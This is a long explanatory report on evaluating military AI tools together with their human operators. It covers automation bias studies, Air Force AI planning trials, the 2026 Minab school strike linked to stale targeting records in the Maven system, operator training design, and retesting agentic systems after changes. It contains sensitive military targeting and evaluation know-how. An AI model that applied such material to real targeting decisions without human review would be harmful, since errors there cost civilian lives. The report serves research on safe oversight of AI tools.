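A tool that does worse in the field than in the laboratory is not necessarily worse than the alternative. People also miss more in snow, in the dark and when they are tired. The National Academies study for the Air Force expects operators to compare an AI tool with how the system performed before it had AI. In one case Manson describes from before Maven, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

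Suppose that soldiers who identify 84% of tanks in good conditions identify only 50% in snow (an invented figure), and that a detector finds 30% in the same snow. The detector does worse than the soldiers but can still help them. If the soldiers and the detector miss tanks independently of each other, together they find 65% (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). The gain disappears if the detector finds only tanks the soldiers would have found anyway, or if its false alarms take up the time the soldiers need to search.

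A failure during a test may also mean that testing is finding faults as intended. Anduril says it conducts thousands of tests a year and fails "a lot". In one trial of its Altius drone, routine checks revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. Reed says in Semafor's *Anduril CEO* that a company is doing very well if the worst criticism of it is that its products sometimes fail in testing.

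This defence is partly sound, because an exercise is a much better place than a battle to discover that a boat will not accept commands. But one successful flight after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, since a drone that crashed half the time would also pass that check half the time. Anduril also cites an Army brigade that it says performed "300 percent more effectively" with its Ghost X drone than units without it, but does not say how effectiveness was measured. A later software fix does not address the parts of the four sailors' complaint that concerned safety and the company's conduct during the exercise.

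How much error is acceptable depends on where the tool will be used. American officials have told Manson that they would accept more risk from algorithms at sea, where a miss would hit water, than in a city, where it would hit civilians. In a declared war zone at sea, they might use a detector that can detect a ship but not identify it. That reasoning assumes that civilian vessels have left the area and that commanders know where their own ships are. A detector that cannot identify ships cannot confirm either assumption.

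## Testing the operator and the tool together

A tool's own score shows how often its output is right. Most military tools only advise a person, though, who may accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The mission depends on the human-AI team, meaning an operator and a tool doing a task together. For a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether an image shows a vehicle, the team's accuracy is

team accuracy = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*R*

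Here *q* is the share of the tool's outputs that are correct, *A* is the share of correct outputs the operator accepts, and *R* is the share of wrong outputs she rejects. A test of the tool alone measures only *q*.

### How a better tool can make a worse team

Suppose analysts working without a tool judge 82% of images correctly. Their unit gives them a detector that is right on 80% of images, then replaces it with one that is right on 88%. The analysts accept 95% of the right outputs from either detector. They caught 70% of the old detector's mistakes because they had learned to expect them, but they trust the new one more and catch only 20% of its mistakes. For 1,000 images, the results are:

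| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 800 | 880 |
| Right outputs that analysts accept | 760 | 836 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs that analysts reject | 140 | 24 |
| Team's correct answers | 900 | 860 |

The detector improved by eight points, but the team got four points worse. The analysts would have to catch 64 of the new detector's 120 mistakes, or 53%, for the team to do as well as before.

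Some evidence suggests that people check a tool less when it is consistently good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed bad advice significantly more often when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That finding concerns consistency as well as accuracy, so it does not show that every improvement in a tool makes people check it less.

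The team's accuracy can fall even if the analysts stay alert. Suppose the 80 mistakes that the new detector avoids were all obvious ones that the analysts used to catch. The analysts would still catch 60 of the remaining 120, and the team would give 896 correct answers in total. Fixing the 80 mistakes would not help the team, because the analysts already caught them, and the analysts would now wrongly reject four of the corrected outputs.

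### The three-arm design

Testers can detect these effects by scoring people alone, the tool alone, and people with the tool on comparable problems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) names the two main comparisons. A team shows human augmentation if it does better than people alone, and human-AI synergy if it also does better than the tool alone. In the example, the old detector produced both. The new one produced augmentation, with the team scoring 86% against 82% for people alone, but no synergy, because the detector alone would have scored 88%.

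If law or policy requires a person to approve each output, a unit cannot use the tool alone, so it should base its adoption decision on the augmentation comparison. The tool-only arm is still worth running because a team that scores below its own tool is wasting some of the tool's value, which a different interface or division of work might recover.

An analyst shouldn't judge the same image twice, because she may remember it. Half the analysts can therefore use the tool on the first set of images and work unaided on the second, while the other half do the reverse. Analysts need the same time limit with and without the tool, and they need practice with it before the test begins. Judgments by the same analyst are correlated, so twelve analysts who judge 100 images each don't supply 1,200 independent results. Testers have to allow for differences between analysts when they calculate the confidence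 interval.

### What to measure

Besides accuracy, testers should record how long the team takes from receiving the input to making a decision, including time spent checking. They should also measure workload. Operators often report this in a questionnaire, rating mental demand, time pressure and effort. A team that matches the accuracy of unaided analysts with half the effort may be worth having, since tired analysts make more mistakes later in a shift.

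Also measuring how often operators accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones helps to explain the accuracy figure. Accepting too much is called automation bias. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the tool raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues' example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

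### What the experiments find on average

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported all three arms. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

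Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). Chance slightly inflates the second baseline because it is the higher of two measured scores.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

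| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If this hypothesis is correct, the choice of operators could change the result of a test. Novices working with a tool could score lower than the tool alone, while experts working with it could score higher.

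Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis in October 2026 to cover generative AI, which was rare in the earlier experiments. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone, so most researchers in this field still leave out that arm of the experiment. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

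AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A gross error is less likely because the result agrees with the 2024 one, which people compiled. In both analyses, chance accounted for less than 10% of the variation between results. Some teams gained a great deal and others lost, so neither average predicts how a particular cell of analysts will perform.

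### Automation bias in national-security decisions

Two related experiments put people in a more military role. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. A team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave advice, and the participant could change the answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

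The estimated chance that people would switch answers after AI advice rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence that later fades.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also had little skill at the task. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft, and guessing would have given 2.5. The advice was right in only about half of the trials. Real tools are usually more reliable, so the experiment shows who is easily swayed rather than how well people would work with a good tool.

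Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing.

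The comparison is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and cadets are not working analysts. The experiment could measure only errors of commission, because participants never had a chance to act on their own when the adviser gave no advice.

The reported figures for algorithm aversion should be read with more caution. Kahn and colleagues classify 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians' as rejections of correct advice. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would count as rejecting the advice. If the cadets' first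 answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice, about 200 of the 229 recorded "rejections" would be of this kind. Testers can avoid the problem by counting only trials in which the operator's first answer differs from the tool's output.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force ran three trials in 2025, called DASH, in which software companies built tools to help officers plan operations. The second, in July, focused on choosing a weapon for each target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, teams using AI competed against teams without it. The tools produced ten courses of action (outline plans) in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes.

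*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article by Henley, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors are harder for people to catch than absurd ones.

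The eight seconds do not include the time officers need to check the plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, ten plans take the team about ten minutes. That is still less than 16 minutes, but the advantage is far smaller than the 400-fold one that Breaking Defense calculated for the software. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, checking one vendor's output would take more than 100 hours. The Air Force collected data on the operators' workload, but its article gives no figures.

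The third trial, in September, covered wider problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced in about 19 minutes. The 97% belongs to the best tool, and the article gives no range for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, listed other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

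- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under time pressure.
- One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The operators worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use.
- The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that its software could read them.

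Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The trial did not fully simulate weather, which staff introduced by hand, so the 97% is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the problem with clouds.

The Air Force published a score for people and a score for the best tool, but none for people using the tools. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A score for people using the tools would have shown whether she and her colleagues turned those outputs into sound plans or approved the flawed ones. DefenseScoop covered a further trial in Las Vegas in May 2026, in which the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools. All three scores from that trial would be more useful to a planning staff than another comparison of speed.

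### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a September Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, cites officials who took part in the inquiry and describe a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

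Accounts of the death toll differ. Bloomberg's September report gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, also including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. An earlier Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), put the total at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children.

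The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the American record still listed it as a military facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database that supplies targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the record.

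The White House wanted the opening attack to be overwhelming, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also reduced the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one from such a team reviewed the site.

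A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that no evidence implicates its software and that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for finding faults in it. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the outdated data, according to Military Times. These statements are compatible with the inquiry officials' account. A company can be right about what its contract covers even when users believe something else, and relying on a check that the software does not perform is also a human error. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not uncommon.

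Several points remain unestablished:

- **What put the school on the list.** EconoTimes interprets Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Bloomberg's own wording is that someone fed the site into Maven with other potential targets and that it "emerged" as a recommended one, which leaves the roles of software and staff unclear.
- **Why staff expected a warning.** The officials could not explain it, and the public accounts do not describe what Maven's screen showed about the age of the record.
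- **Whether another safeguard would have worked.** Bloomberg's sources did not know if a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site.
- **Who is legally responsible.** The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon says that the matter is still under investigation.

If the officials are right about what the staff expected, people made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure this form of automation bias. A better object detector would not have helped, because the mistake was in the record.

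### A test with outdated records

A problem set could have exposed this weakness if it had included deliberately outdated records and scored the whole staff. Suppose the builders prepare 3,000 invented sites and give 60 of them a record that recent evidence contradicts. The evidence might be a new satellite image or, as at Minab, an analyst's remark in a separate system. Planning staff then produce a target list at wartime speed. The main score is the share of outdated records they catch before approval, and a second score counts the valid targets they wrongly reject.

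The results might be as follows:

| | Outdated records caught, of 60 |
|---|---|
| Staff with their older methods | 42 |
| Software alone | 0 |
| Staff with the software | 12 |

The software's score for finding and ranking valid targets could be excellent throughout. To separate over-reliance from haste, the testers could run the third arm again with more time. If the staff still caught only 12, they were probably relying on the software to do the checking. If they caught 40, the pace was the main problem. The testers should also ask participants beforehand which checks they think the software performs, so that any misunderstanding is revealed before anyone plans a strike.

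The test must cover the whole chain of review because extra reviewers may add little. Suppose 32 outdated records pass through five reviews. If each review independently catches half of those that reach it, only one gets through. If all five reviewers read the same database entry and none looks at a new image, all 32 get through. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the school's military classification stayed high at every stage.

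The number of planted records is a compromise between measuring the miss rate precisely and keeping outdated records rare. If the staff caught all 60, the rule of three would put their miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, assuming independent results. Planting 60 among only 120 sites would take less work, but participants would soon distrust every record and check far more carefully than they do at work. Using all 3,000 sites, spread over several exercises, would keep the outdated records rare.

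Builders could have anticipated this problem before the Minab strike. Bloomberg's June report describes targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s that was 10 or 20 years old, and an effort from 2017 to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. GAO criticised the main database in 2020 for "long-standing deficiencies". A test could have shown commanders that their staff, working at that pace, would probably miss errors like the one in the school's record, though it could not have corrected the record itself.

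Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning, so they may check less carefully themselves. Suppose the software flags 60% of outdated records, and staff catch 70% without it. If staff keep checking everything, and the software and staff miss records independently, 12% of outdated records get through. If staff examine only what the software flags, 40% get through, compared with 30% before they had the software.

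## How test results change what operators do

A commander who learned from a test that software flags only 60% of outdated target records could tell the planning staff and expect them to keep checking the records it doesn't flag. That expectation depends on the fourth premise of the argument for problem sets, that operators learn the results and rely on the tool accordingly. Experiments only partly support this premise. Test results change how much people rely on a tool, but often their trust in all its outputs rises or falls, and they don't learn which ones to doubt.

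A unit can report a problem set's scores to its operators, let them work through the problems and see the answers, or let them add their own problems. Most experiments on these methods recruited members of the public online, so they are better evidence of how people in general react than of how trained analysts do.

### Reporting the scores

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked each of 1,994 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether 40 real speed-dating participants would want to see their date again. After each prediction, the workers saw a model's answer and could change their own. The researchers told some workers that the model had been correct on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier data set, and told others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model answers. After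 20 predictions, a screen showed that the model had got 80% of them right.

Before that screen appeared, people who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than those who had heard 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the screen and about 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

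Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions. When it got only 55% right, people who had been told it was 60% accurate and people who had been told it was 90% accurate then followed it about equally often. The stated accuracy still made a difference when the two figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

Giving so much weight to 20 cases is sometimes a mistake. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%, so a large test under the same conditions should count for more. But a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer right only about 6 times in 100,000, so people who saw that result were right to discount the claim. The analyst in the snowbound cell was right to discount the detector's average for the same reason.

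People can also misread an accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked participants to detect deceptive text with a machine's help. Telling them that the machine was 50% accurate raised their trust in its predictions, although 50% is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency. A report to analysts should therefore say "8 of 20 snow alerts were correct" as well as "40%". Accuracy statements may not reliably raise trust, since *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise it.

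Even a label without a number can change reliance, as the words "extensively tested" did for the West Point cadets.

People can also underuse a tool after hearing a good score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants heard that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. They would have scored about 76% by copying the AI if it did as well on these questions as it had before. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging from its statistics.

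### Showing confidence with each output

An analyst cannot tell from an overall score which alert to doubt, but might be able to from a well-calibrated confidence score on each alert. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 Mechanical Turk workers, who predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was right about 84% of the time. With each case, some workers saw a message stating how many times out of 10 the model's prediction was correct for similar people.

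The messages helped workers trust the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. This held even when workers decided whether to delegate a case before seeing the model's answer. But better calibration did not by itself make their final decisions more accurate. In a second experiment, workers saw how each fact had influenced the model's prediction, but this had no perceptible effect on calibration.

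Calibrated trust may not improve results if the analyst does no better than the detector on the cases she takes over. Suppose a detector gives yes-or-no answers on 100 images. It is right on 76 of the 80 for which its confidence is high and on 12 of the other 20, for a total of 88. An analyst sensibly takes over those 20. If she also gets 12 right, because the images are too blurry for her too, the total is still 88. If she has a second image of each scene from another sensor and gets 18 right, the total rises to 94. A unit that displays confidence scores should therefore also give analysts an independent way to check the doubtful cases.

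### A scorecard from intelligence standards

US intelligence agencies have standards for judging whether a human analyst's report deserves trust. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) adapts them to AI tools. Users rate a tool from 1 to 4 on each of nine criteria, including sourcing, treatment of uncertainty, logic and accuracy, for a total between 9 and 36.

*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested the scorecard with professionals, using two versions of each of two tools. One version gave the user much more information, such as the AI's confidence or the original documents, while the other worked more like a black box. Airport security officers used the first tool to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used the second to search documents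 and write a report on a fictional terrorist threat. After exclusions and dropouts, 146 officers and 23 analysts remained.

| | Face matching: more information | Face matching: less | Report writing: more information | Report writing: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 (report score) | 3.33 (report score) |

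The differences in scorecard totals were statistically significant for both tools. The difference in general trust was significant only for face matching, and the difference in performance was not significant for either tool. The report-writing experiment had 11 analysts in one group and 12 in the other, so it could have detected only a large effect.

The results also suggest that the officers added little to the algorithm's accuracy. The algorithm was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones. The set contained 40 of each, so the algorithm alone would have scored roughly 78%, about the same as the officers who used it.

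A high MAST rating is weak evidence that a tool is accurate. Officers rated the more informative version higher for accuracy (2.82 against 2.42), although the two versions made similar errors. Razin and Alexander warn of this effect, citing research in which the appearance of transparency alone raised trust. Developers can still use the scorecard to remind themselves what information to supply. Two of the scorecard's creators co-wrote the paper, but they plainly reported that performance did not improve.

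### Working through the problems

Practice can teach people where a tool fails if the pattern of failures is simple. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which an AI named Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. Pressing a "compute" button gave the right answer but earned nothing. By the reliance rule, a worker should accept a verdict only if its chance of being correct is above 16/(4 + 16), or 80%. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

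In one version, Marvin was wrong on every small circle and right on everything else. One worker learned to overrule it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers scored lower when Marvin was wrong on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more visible features.

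Random errors made the pattern harder to learn. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others. When it was also wrong on 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version. They excluded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, so ordinary workers may learn less than these results suggest.

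The vehicle detector resembles the hardest version because it makes some mistakes in every kind of weather. An analyst might never work out the pattern from individual answers. But weather is a single feature she can usually recognise, so a trainer can tell her the rule and reinforce it with practice.

Limiting a tool to narrow tasks also makes its errors easier to spot. Major General Luke Cropsey, who leads the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators on such tasks still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like.

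### Adding problems

Operators can improve a problem set by adding cases from their own work, such as a convoy that the detector missed, but doing so may lower their trust in the tool regardless of how accurate it is. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that participants who corrected an image detector's output trusted it less than those who did not. Whether the detector's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no significant effect on their trust.

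Writing test problems differs from correcting outputs, but an analyst who submits only convoys the detector missed also spends her time on its mistakes. The office that maintains the problem set could send her the detector's results on both her own problems and a random sample from the same days, so that she could see how typical the failures were.

### A training session for the vehicle detector

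Suppose the invented cell has to train 12 analysts in about an hour. Checking an alert takes so long that the reliance rule favours acting at once on clear-day alerts, checking those in dust and ignoring those in snow. The session could run as follows:

1. Each analyst writes down how many of the next 20 alerts she expects to be correct in each kind of weather. She then decides what to do with 30 alerts, ten from each, without seeing the answers.
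2. The trainer gives the test results as counts: 19 of 20 alerts correct in clear weather, 14 of 20 in dust and 8 of 20 in snow. The trainer adds that the snow figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 4 to 12, and lists the conditions that nobody has tested, such as night.
3. The analysts practise on 60 new alerts in groups of three, each with one alert from clear weather, one from dust and one from snow. They choose to act, check or ignore, and then see the answer and a running count for each kind of weather. The first 30 images carry a weather label and the rest do not.
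4. The analysts judge another 60 alerts, 20 from each kind of weather in random order, without labels or answers. The trainer mixes in five night images. The right choice for those is to check, because the analysts have no test result to rely on.

The groups of three keep the difference between clear and dusty conditions visible to analysts. If the session began with 20 clear-day alerts, analysts would see 19 correct ones and might then trust alerts in dust just as much.

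The practice alerts should be correct at exactly the rates found in testing. If 20 snow alerts were drawn at random, 12 or more would be correct about 6% of the time, and analysts who practiced on such a set would leave believing that the detector was usually right in snow.

The session needs 50 snow alerts with known answers, but the testers scored only 20, so someone has to label more images first. If the labellers draw those images at random before the trainer selects any, the results will also make the snow figure more precise.

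The main measure is the share of alerts that analysts act on without checking. The table gives two possible outcomes:

| | Before training | After training that works | After training that only teaches distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 90% | 25% |
| Dust | 75% | 15% | 15% |
| Snow | 70% | 5% | 5% |

Reliance in dust and snow falls by the same amount in both outcomes, so the trainer also needs the clear-day figures to tell them apart. With the values in the earlier reliance table, an analyst loses an average of 0.15*B* on each needless check on a clear day.

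One session provides little evidence about an individual analyst. An analyst who acts on none of the 20 snow alerts might still act on up to about 14% of such alerts in the long run, by the same calculation testers use for a run without failures. The trainer should repeat the fourth step with new alerts a few weeks later, both to gather more evidence and to check whether the analyst has retained the lesson.

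### False confidence and software updates

Practice can do harm if the problems are unrepresentative. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, 20 cases weakened the effect of a much larger test. A vendor who demonstrated 20 successes could presumably do the same. Matching the practice set to the tested rates prevents this for known conditions, but the set can't include a disguise that nobody has thought of. The night images in the session are a partial remedy because they give analysts practice at recognising when they have no evidence, though this is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

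Trainers should not rely on analysts' opinions of a training session. Participants in the tutorials described in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* called them useful but could not understand why the model treated certain words as signs of deception.

Updating a model can make good operator training misleading. Bansal and colleagues summarise their earlier finding that a more accurate version of a model can make a team perform worse if it introduces errors where people had learned to trust it. Suppose the old detector is right on 800 of 1,000 images and the new one is right on 880, including only 760 of the original 800. The new version fixes 120 old errors but adds 40 that analysts have no reason to expect.

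Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions to avoid such errors, even if accuracy drops somewhat. Where that isn't possible, the trainer can build a short practice set from the 40 new errors and a sample of the images that both versions get right. The sample is included because analysts who saw only the errors might stop trusting the update altogether.

### Operators under pressure

None of these experiments can show how an operator would use test results in combat. Mechanical Turk workers risk a few cents and have time to think. The security officers and intelligence analysts in the scorecard study were professionals, but volunteers in a simulation.

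DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme came closer by measuring trust in flight. It developed AI that could fly a fighter in a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. In 2021 DARPA described flights in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa, with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, so that the AI appeared to be flying while the pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task. The researchers could compare the time the back-seat pilot spent looking outside to check on the aircraft with the time he spent on his task.

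Recording how often a pilot looks outside measures checking directly, while a questionnaire records only what he says about his trust. But a pilot may look outside out of habit, or look rarely because he is busy. To find out whether pilots' trust was calibrated, researchers would have to vary the quality of the AI's flying and see whether pilots looked outside more often as it got worse. DARPA's 2021 description covered the method but gave no results of this kind.

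Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that fly with piloted fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). As the Patriot crews' training shows, simulations and exercises will help calibrate trust only if they include drone failures, because a crew that sees only successes can't practise stopping a bad engagement.

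The Air Force faces the same problem with AI agents. Getting leaders and operators comfortable with them will require new doctrine, training and permissions, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), a Defense One article from September. At a conference that month, a technology chief from Epirus, which sells directed-energy weapons, said trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to stop incoming drones (*‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett, 2026). Short deadlines make advance training more important, because nobody can study test results during an attack.

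General AI training is already under way. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that an Air Force team of about 100 people was preparing a course in basic AI literacy for everyone, and that about 500 sailors had taken a Navy orientation class. Such courses can explain why AI tools fail, but an analyst also needs to know the conditions in which the detector she uses makes mistakes.

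Supervisors can check whether operators apply that knowledge in real work. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance but does not test the idea. The cell could do this from its own log. If an analyst acted on 90% of clear-day alerts and 88% of snow alerts without checking them, her supervisor would know she needed another session before the next snowfall.

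## Keeping test evidence valid as systems change

What an analyst learns about a detector from a test report or training session applies to one version in one configuration. The configuration includes the model's parameters, its settings, the computer that runs it and the data feeds connected to it. For a language-model agent, it also includes the tools the agent can use and the contents of its memory. If any of these change, the old score is evidence about the previous system, and someone has to show whether it may still be a good guide to the new one.

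### What breaks the link between a score and a tool

Some changes are easy to notice because somebody installs something. Others happen during ordinary use:

| Change | Example | Does the version number change? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers add snow images to the vehicle detector's training data | Yes |
| Replaced model | A vendor puts a newer language model behind a summarising tool | Usually, though a vendor that hosts the model may not tell users |
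| New data source | A cell starts using images from a second satellite | No |
| Stored memory | A planning agent keeps its notes from last week's session | No |
| Tools chosen at run time | An agent queries a database that it never used in the test | No |

Successful retraining can still make a tool worse for some of its users. Suppose that new training images raise the vehicle detector's precision in snow from 40% to 70% but lower it in clear weather from 95% to 93%. With the winter mix of alerts used earlier, overall precision rises from 72.5% to about 79%. With the summer mix, it falls from 91.9% to 90.7%. A desert cell would therefore be right to keep the old version, even though the developers can fairly call the new one an improvement.

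Replacing a language model can disrupt other programs that read its output. Suppose the old model marked doubtful reports "NOT CONFIRMED", and a display program turns those words into a red flag. If the new model writes "unconfirmed" instead, the red flags disappear, even if its summaries are more accurate.

Stored memory and run-time tools cause a different problem. Testers normally retest after a declared change, and in these cases nobody declares one.

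### The August 2026 study

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how far existing test methods can cope with agents. The immediate reason was the Pentagon's Agent Network, which the department announced in June 2026 with a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. Eight assumptions emerged, in four clusters:

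| Cluster | What established methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent combines tools and plans into actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
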